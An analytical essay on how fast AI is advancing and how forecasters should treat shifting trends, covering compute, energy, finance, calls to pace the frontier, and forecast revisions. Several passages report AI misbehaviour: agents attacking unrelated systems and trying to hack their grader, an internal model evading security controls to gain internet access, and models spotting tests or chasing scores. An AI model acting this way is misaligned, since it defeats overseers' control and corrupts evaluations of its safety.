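Grid connections are already a problem in some places. A utility may have to build new lines and substations before it can supply a large data centre. Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the IEA's projections lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can support. Developers can build elsewhere or install gas turbines on site, so a shortage of power will probably raise costs and slow growth rather than stop it.

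The IEA also names shortages of chip packaging and memory. An AI processor needs very fast memory right beside it, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of that memory. New factories take years to build, but high prices encourage manufacturers to expand, so the shortages should ease unless demand keeps growing as fast as supply.

American export controls slow China rather than the frontier, by restricting sales of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

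### Money

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off.

OpenAI gives them some reason to worry. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. According to The Next Web, the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs. OpenAI has also put off a public share sale, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "ill-advised" while safety was such a concern, according to TheWrap's *Inside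 Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

But investors are still funding the leading companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share sale on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

If investment did fall, training would not slow immediately. Companies would still receive chips they had already paid for, and builders would finish most of the data centres under construction. A large data centre takes roughly one to three years to build, and training and testing a model in it takes several more months. A cut in new projects in late 2026 would therefore mostly affect models from 2028 onwards.

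A company that ran out of cash would slow down much sooner, because it could give up rented chips or switch them from research to serving paying customers within weeks. Halving its research compute would undo about seven months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. The effect on hardware could be worse than in the AI winters, when chipmakers had plenty of other customers. AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a collapse in their spending would leave chipmakers with less money for new factories.

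### Data, longer tasks and harder ideas

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text worth training on, and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of about 10^26 operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs 20 trillion tokens. A run that used all 300 trillion would need 15 times as much text and a model 15 times as large, so it would take 225 times as much compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, going from 10^26 operations to a run that size would take almost four years.

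Companies that train smaller models on more text, or that keep only the best pages, reach the limit sooner. But Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can be trained on the same text about four times with almost as much benefit as from new text. A shortage of text will probably make pretraining less efficient well before stopping it.

Reinforcement learning depends instead on checkable tasks, and developers can buy or build more. ChinaTalk notes that leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest tasks, which often sell for far less a few months later.

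A more awkward problem is that useful tasks are getting longer. A model usually has to finish an attempt before the training program can grade it. If training tasks double in length every four months, and the computing needed for each attempt grows in proportion, an attempt will need eight times as much computing after a year. A company whose compute has grown fourfold could then run only half as many attempts. Attempts also take longer to finish, and extra chips don't help much because each step depends on the one before. Developers can reduce the computing needed by grading parts of a task, or by training on short tasks and hoping that the skills carry over to longer ones. The length of tasks that models could complete was still growing quickly in early 2026, so longer training tasks had not yet caused an obvious slowdown.

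New ideas also get harder to find, so research has to keep growing to keep up the pace of progress. If the supply of chips grows more slowly, so will the number of experiments, and researchers could find fewer new ideas.

### How much would slower compute growth matter?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this double effect. They made three main assumptions:

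1. The length of task a model can complete depends on its effective compute.
2. Algorithmic efficiency follows the idea equation, with compute for experiments as the only research input.
3. Companies divide their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions.

If *g* is the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the time horizon is then

*ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*.

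The number *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The 1 in the brackets comes from larger training runs, and *λ*/*β* comes from the better algorithms that more experiments produce. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

The estimate of *ε* comes from comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The estimate was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

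They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. When they included human researchers in the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they assumed that each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

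Their dates are already outdated because they assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the doubling time stays at three and a half months, models will reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in spring 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins.

The proportional rule is still useful. If the growth of AI computing slowed from 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year, as in the electricity example, the rule implies that a doubling time of 3.5 months would lengthen to about 6.4 months. This large slowdown would only return AI to roughly its pace between 2019 and 2025.

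The rule would overstate the slowdown if AI researchers can make up for missing chips, which Whitfill and colleagues assume they cannot. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that compute limits would slow the trend only "somewhat", and that AI research would be substantially automated once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best models' time horizons are now near that length, and METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. This favours METR's forecast of a milder slowdown, but nobody can test either forecast until compute growth slows.

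### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take control of computers across the whole internet.

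Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from their faults. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have far more to study. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
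2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours. President Donald Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. UA.News reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, also disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

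An agreement to slow down can be hard to reach even when rival companies support it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI with genetic engineering, where scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 and did much to keep research from getting ahead of safety. But those scientists weren't competing for customers, and competition can lead companies to hide safety problems. Boeing, for example, hid the limitations of its 737 Max to keep up with Airbus. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as an illegal cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

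### Why a limit on loss would not be enough

In OpenAI's post on pretraining loss, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. They would then set a new limit and a new safety requirement. He expects more transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the pace METR measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

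An advantage of limiting loss is that it keeps measuring the same thing, even though benchmarks become too easy and new abilities can appear that nobody thought to test. But Pachocki concedes that companies test on different text, which makes their losses hard to compare.

Kaplan agreed that the industry needed shared measures but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, for example, would have hit such a limit before the more capable o3. Companies could also manipulate the measure, for instance by leaving out training text that resembles the test.

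A limit might even make AI less safe. IT之家 reports that Kaplan is concerned companies barred from better pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's models with more pretraining have scored better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But larger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, so part of that improvement may not be real.

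Kaplan would combine benchmark scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. The combination would be harder to game than a limit on loss, but companies would have more to argue about when the measures disagreed.

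### What have companies actually done?

Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They did not say what should happen to a company that broke those limits.

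On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit on the use of AI to develop AI. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller research runs are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay.

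Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on capabilities. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model meanwhile, so the wait slows their work only a little. If the help that researchers get from AI doubles every year, a permanent 14-day lag makes that help about 3% smaller at any given time. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under the same assumption, a 90-day lag would make the help about 16% smaller.

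Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original November date or see when training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. It also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a six-week delay is too short to show much about whether Anthropic would accept a serious loss of business for safety.

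In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any company setting its own pace, particularly when the company proposing the rules is ahead. This is a good argument for outside enforcement, which Amodei also says he wants.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes one way to enforce a slowdown. Companies would log what every chip was doing, and auditors would check the share of compute used to improve capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the compute serves customers. Dean and Larsen admit that basic logging would be easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

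Cutting research's share of computing capacity from 66% to 20% would divide research compute by 3.3, which is one year's growth at today's rate. If the share then stayed at 20%, research compute would again grow at the old rate, but from a lower level. The policy would therefore slow progress for a while and delay AI by roughly a year, but it would not slow AI permanently unless the share kept falling.

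### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI down could delay cures for diseases. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Whether the delay is worth it depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra time would reduce the risk, and nobody has reliable numbers for either.

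Competition is the more common objection. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If one company stops, its American rivals will soon overtake it. If they all stop for a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed, China could take the lead.

However, Chinese companies probably wouldn't continue at full speed. ChinaTalk argues that they depend heavily on following American ones. They learn which methods work, and train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, though the American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to account for most of the difference. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

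The estimate rests on scarce evidence about distillation, and Chinese companies' dependence on it may also be weakening. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that outsiders can harvest by 90% to 99%. That protects the American lead, but it also means Chinese companies would lose less if American companies slowed down. In programming, the skill that matters most for building better AI, they can still learn from the code a model writes and check it by running tests. ChinaTalk still concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead. That seems reasonable for a delay of a few months, but much less certain for a year or more.

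The United States could also slow China's AI progress with tighter export controls. Amodei supports three bills to do this, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Models that anyone can download also limit what a slowdown by the leading companies could achieve. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or make every user keep its safeguards, so a slowdown could delay more dangerous abilities but couldn't remove those that downloaded models already have.

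Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that shut out smaller rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas AI regulation is a public issue on which voters distrust the industry. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to define which companies those are, so the critics' concern is still hard to dismiss.

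### Slower releases can hide fast progress

Companies can also keep developing AI at full speed and release it later. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and has now paused the general release of new frontier models while its safety measures catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

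When the delay between building and releasing models grows, AI progress looks slower to the public than it is. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 20 points a year on a capability index, and over one year the delay before release grows from two months to six. The best public model at the end of the year is only eight months newer than the one at the start, so it scores about 13 points higher. Progress seems to have slowed by a third, although the company is improving its models as fast as before. If the delay shrinks back to two months over the following year, the best public model gains about 27 points, and progress seems to speed up.

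OpenAI's loss curve partly avoids this problem because it includes an unreleased model. UA.News reports that the company has promised to keep publishing its results, which could reveal pretraining progress that its product releases don't show.

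## How should a forecaster treat a rate that keeps changing?

Forecasters who can't see companies' unreleased models may not know how fast AI is progressing today, let alone how fast it will progress next year. They can extend the whole trend or only the recent part of it, model the inputs, or use judgement informed by past cases, but each method fails in different circumstances.

Extending the whole trend uses the most data, so noise affects the forecast least. This works well when the underlying rate is steady, but fails after a lasting change in the rate. Ho and colleagues used the trend in the best models' capability scores up to September 2024 to forecast the following year. They found that the forecast was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived just after the data ended.

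A forecaster who extends only the recent trend will detect a change in the rate sooner, but the forecast will be wrong if the recent pace was a temporary burst. It can also be extreme if the forecaster assumes that the acceleration will continue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if Anthropic's recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

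A forecaster who models the inputs can predict a change before it appears in the results. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, could forecast a slowdown from OpenAI's spending plans when growth in time horizons had not yet slowed. This method fails if the model omits or underestimates an input that turns out to matter.

A forecaster using judgement can allow for things absent from the data, such as a new law, but may compare the present with the wrong past cases. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

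### Reacting late and chasing noise

Suppose time horizons have been doubling every seven months and suddenly start doubling every three and a half. Six months later, one forecaster calculates the doubling time from the past two years of data and another from the past six months. With perfect measurements, the first gets 5.6 months, which is still well above the current doubling time, and the second gets the correct 3.5 months.

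Suppose each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of two, roughly the uncertainty in METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. If both forecasters compare only the start and end of their windows, the two-year estimate will typically fall between about 4 and 8 months, while the six-month estimate could easily fall anywhere from 2 to 20 months. Measuring more models in between would help, but the six-month estimate would still be much noisier.

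Estimates over short periods are also sensitive to the choice of test. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. The estimate for the whole series stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

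Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster could detect a change in the rate of progress. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which the rate suddenly doubled, then looked for the change by fitting two straight lines. With a moderate amount of noise, they found it within two or three months if all the models sped up. But when they generated scores with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real.

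On real scores, the method detected the April 2024 break but measured a 1.95-fold acceleration, below the twofold threshold for reporting one. A forecaster who applied that threshold strictly would have ignored the break.

Econometricians have the same difficulty with economic data. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), there is no fully satisfactory way to decide how much old data to use. Just after the rate shifts, there is too little new data to estimate the new rate precisely, but enough accumulates over time. Averaging several forecasts that give different weights to older data may be safer than choosing one.

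In simulations reported in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a procedure that chose how much history to use cut forecast errors by more than a quarter when the underlying relationship had changed, and lost very little accuracy when it hadn't. But METR's revised set has only 14 models, so someone forecasting AI progress has little history to choose from.

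It also helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a break in the trend. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months on the company's own index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether this was a fluke, the result of an unusually large training run, or the start of a feedback loop. Todd thought the first two more likely, but listed what to watch over the next three months, including Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability and whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Later releases would help distinguish the explanations because a feedback loop should keep raising the rate of progress, while a single large training run would raise capabilities only once.

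### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the best models will have a time horizon 100 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That would be 1,200 hours, or about seven months of human work. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings, because 2^6.6 is about 100.

At seven months per doubling, this takes about 46 months, and models get there in December 2029. At three and a half months per doubling, it takes 23 months, and they get there in January 2028. (The 89-day doubling time from METR's new tasks would make it 19 months.)

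Averaging the two doubling times produces a forecast that will be wrong by about a year if either trend holds. The average is 5.25 months, which gives a forecast of 35 months. Todd made this mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and forecast something halfway between the two.

A forecaster does better to keep both trends and give each a probability. The table shows how many months the hundredfold rise takes for different probabilities. To allow for noise, it assumes that the time under each trend follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. The last row adds a 20% chance that companies or governments pause development for a year before models reach the goal.

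| Forecast | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend only | 17 | 23 | 32 |
| Whole trend only | 34 | 46 | 64 |
| 50% recent, 50% whole | 19 | 33 | 57 |
| 70% recent, 30% whole | 18 | 27 | 52 |
| 70% recent, 30% whole, possible pause | 18 | 30 | 55 |

Even with 70% of the weight on the recent trend, the 10% and 90% dates are 34 months apart, more than twice the gap for the recent trend alone. Most of the uncertainty is about which trend will hold. The possible pause moves the median by only three months because it probably won't happen. If the forecaster learned that the pause would happen, every date in the fourth row would move by 12 months.

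New data should change the weights. After seven months, the recent trend predicts a fourfold rise and the old trend a twofold rise. Suppose a new model's measured time horizon is four times the starting value, again with a typical measurement error of a factor of two. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the recent trend should rise from 70% to only 79%, because measurement error could easily produce that result for a model on the old trend. If a measurement after 14 months also matched the recent trend, that result alone would raise the weight from 70% to almost 95%, because the two predictions would by then differ by a factor of four.

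Predicting when AI will reach a given time horizon does not tell us when it will be able to do any particular job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon would let an AI company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They have therefore started to use other evidence too, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI earns.

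### Forecasts that assume no disaster

The worked forecast assumes that no disaster stops AI development. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for 20 years is then 0.99^20, or about 82%.

If a forecaster thinks some technology has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years if no disaster occurs, the unconditional chance could therefore be as low as 0.82 × 90%, or 74%. It would probably be higher, because a disaster might strike after the technology had arrived, or might only delay it. The correction matters much less over short periods. The chance of avoiding disaster for 27 months, the median in the fourth row of the table, is about 98%.

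Forecasts that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down need the same treatment. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is 25% likely, the overall chance is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

Two forecasters who agree about the technology can publish very different numbers when only one of them includes politics in the forecast.

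### How well have forecasters done?

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

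| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
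| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were both above the average forecaster's, one of them well above, but they were still far too low. This was partly because Todd took a middle value between the trends and misread benchmark scores near the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

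This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a quick return to the old trend. It is weaker evidence about who forecasts well in general, because most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster pace of 2024 would continue. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well in these 18 months and badly during the pretraining lull.

In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would triple the growth rate. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

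The experts and superforecasters also gave forecasts assuming AI had become better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed about what such AI would lead to. They still disagreed about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration.

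The study was too small to represent either profession, and its deadline has not passed. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast doesn't settle the question, because it covers one company and measures benchmark scores instead of effective compute.

### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its AI forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By the end of that year its model forecast fully automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update changed little.

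The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

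METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their detailed model of the inputs to AI research had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

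They then compared several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its ability to choose good research directions) gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their input model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May ruled out many of the fastest paths, which made the dates later.

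The methods roughly agree, but several use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect all of those methods. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters are urging companies to slow down.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks that many forecasters reacted months too late and that some are now overreacting. Outsiders had some excuse for reacting late. As thezvi acknowledges elsewhere, someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos. The revision went in the right direction, but its size depends heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI.

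### When will the effects arrive?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI could find promising drugs much faster, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators and companies sped up the trials too.

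If organisations take many years to adopt new AI capabilities, even a large error in forecasting the rate of AI progress may have only a modest effect on when society changes. Suppose a capability takes 46 months to arrive and organisations then need ten years to put it to wide use. Its effects would be almost 14 years away. If the capability took only 23 months to arrive, they would still be almost 12 years away.

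Kapoor and colleagues also think many forecasts of AI automating its own research rely too much on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their first tests of open-ended research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

Todd's scores partly support them. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, even though they badly underestimated AI's capabilities. But the use of AI at work and AI companies' revenue both grew faster than forecasters expected, so adoption has been faster than many people thought. AI research may also be an exception, because the companies that build the models can use them before anyone else. Slow adoption in hospitals, for example, would do little to delay the automation of research at Anthropic.
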